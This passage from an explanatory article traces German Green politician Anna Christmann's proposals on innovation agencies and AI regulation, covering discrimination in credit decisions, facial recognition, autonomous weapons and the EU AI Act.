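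The fullest proposal came in March 2021, when Christmann and Gehring drafted a concept for a national innovation agency with two academics. *D.Innova* (von Grünberg, Helbig and colleagues, 2021) took up an existing debate about a "German transfer community", a funding body for applied research. It added a role for civil society and named the innovation agencies of Sweden, Switzerland and Austria as models.

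The four welcomed SPRIND but thought its restriction to radical breakthroughs shut out most innovation. D.Innova would also support small improvements. It would concentrate on regional networks of universities, smaller firms, local authorities and civic groups, which SPRIND did not use as a criterion. Researchers could apply before they had found a partner to put their idea into practice. Each agency would forward applications that suited the other better.

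| | SPRIND, as planned in July 2018 | INSDA | D.Innova |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Risky projects that could change markets | Useful applications with low returns | Applied research and regional networks |
| Form | Still undecided | Non-profit foundation | Permanent, independent federal agency |
| Subjects | Open | Sustainability and social uses, with an AI focus | Open, but in line with the UN's sustainability goals |
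| Who selects | Experts from research and business | Not specified | Innovation council of 20 members |

Von Grünberg and colleagues called their proposed innovation council sovereign and independent. Its members would serve a single six-year term, so none would have to seek reappointment. But the research and economic affairs ministries would choose an eight-member administrative board, which would elect and supervise the council's members. These rules would protect individual funding decisions from ministers better than they would protect the selection of members.

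Sustainability was a firmer condition here than in the motion's demand on SPRIND. The council would check whether each project was oriented towards and consistent with the UN's 2030 goals. These goals also cover health, economic growth and industry, so the council could admit almost any project or exclude many, depending on how strictly it applied them. But the four authors also wrote that nobody can say for certain in advance what will prove to be an innovation, and that researchers must be able to choose their own topics.

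Von Grünberg and colleagues complained that Germany neglected ideas with a high social value and no immediate commercial use. INSDA was meant to fill this gap, but their other criteria fit awkwardly with that purpose. Their council would assess the market risks and whether a project could convince partners that it was worth exploiting commercially. An application like Christmann's heart attack example could struggle unless the council gave its social value more weight. The plan contains no budget.

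Christmann (2021) submitted *Änderungsantrag zu PB.W-01* in her own name, with 27 co-sponsors, asking the party conference in June to put D.Innova in the election manifesto. She wrote that the parliamentary group had already adopted the idea.

### Tax relief, venture capital and Green IT

To support companies that already do research, Christmann and colleagues wanted the government to introduce its promised research tax credit as soon as possible and aim it clearly at innovative small and medium-sized firms. Such a credit lowers the cost of research without requiring officials to choose projects, so it supports all kinds of innovation but cannot favour socially useful projects.

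The government's bill for a research tax credit had its first reading on 27 June 2019, the day of the SPRIND election, with Kerstin Andreae speaking for the Greens. From 2020 firms of any size could claim a quarter of their research wages, up to 500,000 euros a year, so the law lacked the focus the Greens had asked for. The cap did make the credit matter more to a small firm than to a large corporation. In *Änderungsantrag zu WP-01-K1*, Christmann (2025) proposed amending a manifesto passage that promised to raise the limit on spending that counts towards the credit. By then the limit was 10 million euros a year, so a further increase would mainly have helped firms with large research budgets.

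The motion also called for better access to venture capital, which is money invested in young companies in return for a share of ownership, but did not specify how the government should improve access. Beck, Joswig and colleagues (2026) devoted a separate Green motion to the subject, *Groß denken bei Skalierung und Zukunftsinnovationen*, and described Germany and Europe as having a great deal of unused capital.

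Christmann and colleagues warned that the computing power AI requires could permanently harm German and European climate targets. They asked for more research into energy-saving computing and a national Green IT strategy. According to the Bundestag, the FDP replied in committee that it saw no contradiction between AI and climate protection, because AI could save a lot in logistics. This does not answer the warning, since savings in logistics do not reduce what data centres consume. The Greens accepted both points and listed smart power grids and traffic control among the benefits of AI. They gave no figures for AI's energy use or savings, so the motion does not show how serious they expected the problem to become.

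### The FDP's objection to the state's role

When the FDP objected in committee to the size of the state's role, it did not say which demands it meant. Its own motion asked for state-supported laboratories where smaller firms could try out AI cheaply, and for public funds to mobilise venture capital, according to the Bundestag report. The FDP therefore accepted public money for innovation, and probably objected more to the state deciding what innovation should be for, as the Greens wanted. The two groups disagreed on a related question in April 2019, when the FDP proposed an "innovation principle" for laws and official decisions and the Greens presented the precautionary principle as a driver of innovation. Christmann was among the speakers, according to the Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 19/96* (2019).

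The objection has some force against SPRIND and INSDA. Officials may choose no better than investors, and they risk less of their own money when they keep funding a failing project. Christmann and her colleagues had seen this danger and asked in their interpellation how the government would redirect money from projects that made no progress. SPRIND could at least judge a project by whether it reached the market. INSDA would have needed another measure, such as lives saved or emissions avoided, and the motion does not propose one.

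### SPRIND and the transfer agency after 2021

The Greens entered government with the SPD and the FDP in December 2021. In 2023 the coalition revised SPRIND's legal basis with the SPRIND Freedom Act, which was meant to give the agency more legal and financial flexibility. Christmann was the Green rapporteur for the bill, as the Bundestag (2023) noted at a committee hearing on 8 November, though this role does not show which provisions she influenced. The law took effect at the end of the year. In a leaflet, the Grüne Bundestagsfraktion said that unnecessary bureaucracy had kept SPRIND from reaching its full potential, which suggests that Christmann's 2018 question about the agency's independence was a good one.

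The coalition also planned a German Agency for Transfer and Innovation (DATI) to support cooperation between universities, especially universities of applied sciences, and smaller firms, start-ups and social organisations. The plan resembles D.Innova, but this does not show that it came from Christmann, since the debate about such an agency predated her proposal and three parties negotiated the coalition agreement. DATI had a pilot programme but was not yet in operation when the coalition broke up in November 2024.

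The next government, of CDU/CSU and SPD, took a different course. In February 2026 it answered Green questions about plans for a "German applied research community", a name similar to the one in the debate that D.Innova had taken up (Bundesregierung 2026). In their questions, the Greens noted that the previous government had decided to found DATI. They also asked whether a new umbrella brand, "Initiative Research & Application", would reorganise all federal funding for transfer and coordinate it more closely with the states.

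## Rules for AI, from discrimination to autonomous weapons

In November 2018, Christmann responded to public fears of a superintelligence by calling AI a helpful technology, not a "superpower" (Supermacht). She did not argue that a superintelligence was impossible or say how far off it might be. She assumed that people would continue to decide what AI is used for, and that the task was therefore to master it and choose good purposes. That assumption is reasonable for her examples, such as route planning and farming, but her answer offers less to someone who fears machines that people can no longer control, because that person doubts the assumption. Neither the 2018 AI motion nor her speech of February 2019 mentions superintelligence, so the remark is weak evidence of a settled view.

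According to the Bundestag minutes, she added that AI, like most new technologies, brings potential dangers, and she named autonomous weapons, which could cost many lives. In February, in the debate recorded in the Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 19/81* (2019), she said that leaving AI to autocratic systems such as China would lead to social scoring, in which a state rates its citizens by their behaviour. Both dangers come from what governments do with AI. Marc Jongen of the AfD came closer to the fear she had set aside when he asked whether people would remain the highest authority over algorithms, though he proposed no rule to ensure it.

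René Röspel (SPD), who had disputed her claim about machines and cancer detection, said a year later that the study commission had found AI in medicine works best together with people (Bundestag, *Stenografischer Bericht 138. Sitzung*, 2019). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a Swedish trial in which radiologists using AI found 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, against 73.8 per cent for two radiologists without it. This supports his later point but cannot settle the dispute, since the trial did not test AI alone.

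### Graded rules and a refused loan

The motion deals at greater length with discrimination in everyday decisions. Christmann and colleagues thought that automated decisions could discriminate less than human ones, and wanted Germany to lead in such algorithms. They graded their rules by how strongly a system affects people, so the same software could face different rules depending on its use. When learning algorithms make decisions about citizens in sensitive areas, such as public benefits, education, health care and credit, the law would require the decisions to be traceable and the data behind them to be disclosed. For less sensitive uses, they thought it could be enough to check a system when someone suspected a problem.

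Suppose a bank's learning system refuses a loan to a woman with a steady income. Under the motion, her case could go through four stages:

1. Disclosure: the bank makes the decision traceable and discloses the data it used. She learns that these included her postcode and her part-time contract.
2. Review: if she has good grounds to suspect discrimination, she can have the system checked quickly and simply, in a way that depends on how much harm it can do. The Greens wanted to strengthen the federal anti-discrimination agency for such work and to create independent bodies where necessary.
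3. Court or arbitration: she challenges the decision before a court or, where one exists, a specialised arbitration body.
4. Collective action: a consumer association sues over the discrimination, using a wider right to bring such cases.

Moving from disclosure to review is the hardest step. Discrimination usually shows only when someone compares many applicants. If a lender's system refused 30 of every 100 women and 15 of every 100 men with the same income and repayment record, a woman it refused would still see only her own refusal. The Greens wanted to support non-governmental organisations that already test algorithms for discrimination, which would help, but the motion does not specify whether lenders would have to give them the figures. The problem is greater for less sensitive uses, which are checked only when someone suspects a problem, because no duty of disclosure helps anyone to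 suspect one.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already provided some of this protection. It restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the European Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

### Biased data and private data

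Christmann and her colleagues wrote that only varied training data without distortions could keep AI from repeating existing discrimination, for instance against job applicants who are women or from immigrant families. They also wanted mixed development teams and a professional ethic for developers.

Even an accurate record of past hiring can teach a system to prefer men, if employers preferred them, so better data would not solve the whole problem. Correcting this requires deciding what counts as a fair result, and the motion says only that rules must be found. Jongen instead objected that the Greens wanted to model a virtual world on their ideology and that China would never adopt their standards of diversity. His point about China counts against global rules on bias, but a European rule could still bind anyone who lends or hires in Europe.

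The motion calls for developers to build in data protection from the start (privacy by design) and for AI that needs little data. Tests for bias can require more personal data, however, since an auditor checking whether a system treats immigrants worse has to know which people are immigrants. The EU's AI Act of 2024 allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data for this purpose, under strict conditions.

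The signatories also asked for research into explainable AI, which tries to make the decisions of self-learning systems understandable. They considered this especially important in public administration. They also wanted the law to require traceable decisions, but the motion does not specify what should happen to a system that works well but that nobody can yet explain.

For health data, they proposed voluntary donation to public research institutions, an idea they took from the German Ethics Council. They also wanted the government to examine whether anonymised or artificially generated data could open more records to researchers. Andreas Steier (CDU/CSU) saw potential in the same techniques but differed from the Greens on existing law. He warned against overdoing data policy, while the Green group told the research committee, according to the Bundestag report, that looser data protection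 must not always be the first demand and that the General Data Protection Regulation left plenty of room. A 2024 federal law, passed while the Greens were in government, went beyond donation by allowing data from electronic patient records to go to research unless the patient objects.

### Labels, test areas and the police

The demand for labels concerned platforms with power over public opinion, where AI writes or selects news and sorts feeds. Christmann and colleagues wanted a legal framework to protect the free formation of opinion, with labelling as one possible means. Joana Cotar (AfD) later told the Bundestag that experts had reassured the study commission that social bots, targeted advertising and filter bubbles were not destroying democracy. Röspel interjected that this was because Germany had a strong democracy. Labelling is a mild measure that can be justified even if democracy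 is not under threat, but it would give readers little information about a feed in which AI sorts everything.

In public administration, the Greens wanted test areas where authorities could try out socially desirable AI sooner, while researchers observed. They also proposed criteria for restricting self-learning decision systems in some fields. The idea of test areas had wide support. The FDP proposed lightly regulated laboratories for smaller firms, and Nadine Schön (CDU/CSU) pointed out that the economic affairs ministry already had a programme.

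The motion demands that police use of facial recognition, mass analysis of air passenger data and predictive policing, which uses data to forecast crimes, comply strictly with the rulings of the European Court of Justice and the Federal Constitutional Court. Where needed, it also calls for clear and narrowly limited powers. It does not ask for a ban, although its language on fundamental rights might suggest a tougher position.

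Anke Domscheit-Berg of the Left argued for going further, citing a facial recognition trial at Berlin's Südkreuz station. She said that with 12 million rail passengers a day in Germany, 12,000 innocent people would come under suspicion of terrorism daily. Her figures imply a false alarm rate of only 0.1 per cent. Court rulings can limit who searches for whom, but they cannot remove the problem of false alarms, which comes from scanning so many people to find so few. Her call for red lines may be why the Left voted against the motion in the interior committee.

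### The United Nations, a summit and autonomous weapons

Christmann and colleagues wanted worldwide standards because they thought risky uses such as social scoring could not be regulated effectively without them. The proposed summit would be part of the UN dialogue and follow the model of the climate conferences. Researchers, companies, civil society and politicians would bring national strategies together and agree on common values and measures. They would also discuss new forms of warfare and how AI could help with problems such as climate change.

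Much of this exists in 2026, in a weaker form. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel, and scheduled the dialogue's first meeting for July 2026 in Geneva. The UN advisory body on which Christmann sat had recommended both in 2024. Governments have also held AI summits in Britain, South Korea, France and India since 2023. The climate conferences bring together the parties to a treaty, who can adopt binding agreements, whereas the AI summits have produced declarations that countries are free to ignore. The United States and Britain did not sign the 2025 Paris declaration.

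For weapons, the motion names a specific route, the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The signatories argued against weapons "without real human control", but they asked for a broader ban on lethal weapons with autonomous functions, especially for identifying and attacking targets. Read literally, this could include a missile that a soldier fires at a chosen tank and that recognises the tank by itself in the last seconds.

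Most of the groups rejected fully autonomous killing in some form. The AfD's own motion opposed weapons that make life-and-death decisions by themselves. The SPD told the research committee that Germany and France had started a process against such weapons in 2014, and that the government should support a ban at the UN. It did not want the study commission to handle military questions, because it saw the decision as political and not dependent on whether a weapon contained AI.

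The sharper dispute was over Katja Keul's separate Green motion, which asked that the European Defence Fund not pay for lethal autonomous weapons. Eckhard Gnodtke (CDU/CSU) feared that this would also end research into defence against them. He compared the need for such research to fire brigades' need to understand chemical hazards to deal with an accident. The EU's final rules of 2021 met both concerns by excluding lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control over strikes on people, while still allowing funding for early warning and countermeasures.

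The worldwide ban has made less progress. At the start of 2026, no treaty prohibited autonomous weapons. Government experts were working on elements of an agreement for the convention's review conference in November 2026, but member states decide by consensus, so a single military power can block a ban.

### The warning against over-regulation

In committee, the CDU/CSU linked its warning about over-regulation and the freedom of research to one Green demand. It said the Greens wanted to involve non-governmental organisations in developing AI to prevent discrimination, and called instead for a "breathing" framework for research and development. In the motion, the Greens actually asked for support for organisations that test algorithms, which is a smaller step. Most of the motion's strict rules apply to the use of AI on citizens, so they would hardly affect a laboratory that makes no decisions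 about people, such as whether to grant them a loan.

The warning is more convincing when applied to companies. A start-up that sells credit software would have to document its decisions before it knew whether the product worked. Daniela Kluckert (FDP) made a similar complaint about medicine. She said a joint committee of the health system took two years to assess new aids, and young firms went bankrupt or left in the meantime. Röspel interjected that this was a matter of safety.

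The Greens had already answered in the motion that a consistent legal framework is a precondition for AI, not an obstacle to it. They called for early rules on liability for self-driving cars and protection against faulty automated lending. A bank may indeed hesitate to buy a system if it does not know who is liable for mistakes, but this supports clear rules more than strict ones. A short law with few duties would also give companies certainty, so the case for strictness has to rest on protecting the people affected.

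### The study commission

The CDU/CSU's plan to wait for the study commission gave considerable weight to that body, which had 19 members of the Bundestag and 19 outside experts. In a separate paper before the commission began work, the Greens had demanded that it sit in public. This fitted the motion's argument that trust in AI requires transparency and participation. But members can change their minds more easily in closed meetings, and Röspel praised the search for common ground across party lines.

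The commission divided its work among project groups. It had covered the economy, the state and health, among other subjects, by December 2019, when the Bundestag debated its interim results for an hour. Dieter Janecek and Tabea Rößner spoke for the Greens. Christmann, though a member of the commission, did not speak.

The final report appeared in October 2020 and was about 800 pages long. Its guiding idea was AI centred on people, and members who disagreed with the majority attached dissenting opinions. So many people worked on the text that it is hard to tell what Christmann contributed. The Greens demanded that the government carry out the recommendations before the next election, but that was only eleven months away.

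### From the motion to the EU's AI Act

By then the European Commission had taken the lead on regulation. Its white paper of February 2020 proposed binding rules for high-risk uses, identified by sector and purpose, and a voluntary label for the rest. These two levels resembled those in the 2018 motion. In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, which had four levels: banned practices, high-risk systems, systems subject to transparency requirements, and everything else.

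The Greens' manifesto for the 2021 election called for a European framework graded by risk. In the coalition agreement they signed that December, the Greens, the SPD and the FDP backed the AI Act but wanted EU law to rule out biometric recognition in public spaces and automated scoring by the state. These documents do not show which of the positions Christmann shaped.

The Act took effect in August 2024. In October 2025, after Christmann had left the Bundestag, *Vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz ermöglichen* (Lenhard, von Notz and colleagues, 2025) set out how the Greens wanted Germany to apply it. Konstantin von Notz and Franziska Brantner are the only named signatories of both Green motions.

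| Use of AI | 2018 motion | AI Act | 2025 motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, benefits, education | Traceable decisions, disclosed data | High risk | No separate demand |
| Face recognition in public by police | Limits set by the courts | Live use banned with exceptions; later use allowed under conditions | Rule out both |
| Predictive policing | Limits set by the courts | Banned if based only on profiling a person | Not mentioned |
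| Social scoring | Worldwide rules | Banned | Not mentioned |
| AI-generated content | Labels as one option | Labels for deepfakes and some texts | Enforce labels, punish abusive deepfakes |
| Less sensitive uses | Checks on suspicion | Mostly no special duties | No separate demand |
| Autonomous weapons | Ban through the UN | Outside the Act | Not mentioned |

The motion and the Act classify similar uses of AI as sensitive, but the motion concentrated on what a person can do after a refusal, while the Act works largely like product safety law. Before selling a credit-scoring system, a provider must manage the risks, check the training data, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. The Act also gives the woman in the loan example the right to an explanation and to complain, and lets consumer associations bring collective cases, but it creates no arbitration body. In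 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate proposal on liability for AI.

The 2018 grading also depends on knowing what a system is for. A general-purpose model can write a poem or assess a loan application, so it has no single place on such a scale. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had the same weakness, and EU lawmakers added separate rules for these models before adopting the Act.

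The biggest change in the Green position concerns facial recognition. Lenhard and colleagues demanded that Germany use the freedom the Act leaves to national law to exclude AI-based biometric identification in public spaces, both live and afterwards, arguing that it ends anonymity there. But they accepted that police might, in narrow exceptional cases, identify an individual suspect in a very serious crime, for example by comparing a picture with images on the internet. The Act bans face databases built by indiscriminately collecting pictures online, and the signatories accused the interior minister of planning such a database. They admitted that it was unclear how far a lawful search was technically possible, and suggested that security authorities develop one in a supervised test area.

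Most of the Greens' 17 demands were about enforcement. The government had already partly missed the deadline for setting up supervision, and its draft law provided no clear budget for staff. The Greens wanted enough posts at the Federal Network Agency, which was to supervise the market, and binding time limits for handling complaints. They also asked for a public register of the AI systems that federal authorities use, including the systems' effects on fundamental rights. The register would help people who have suspicions about an AI system but lack information, though only for the state's own systems.

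Lenhard and colleagues also asked for little bureaucracy and a single point of contact for companies, which addresses part of the CDU/CSU's old complaint. They named AI agents as a new source of risk for consumers, data protection, IT security and competition, and wanted the government to examine whether existing laws covered them. Finally, they demanded that the whole Act apply on its original timetable. Four weeks later, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, which include credit scoring.
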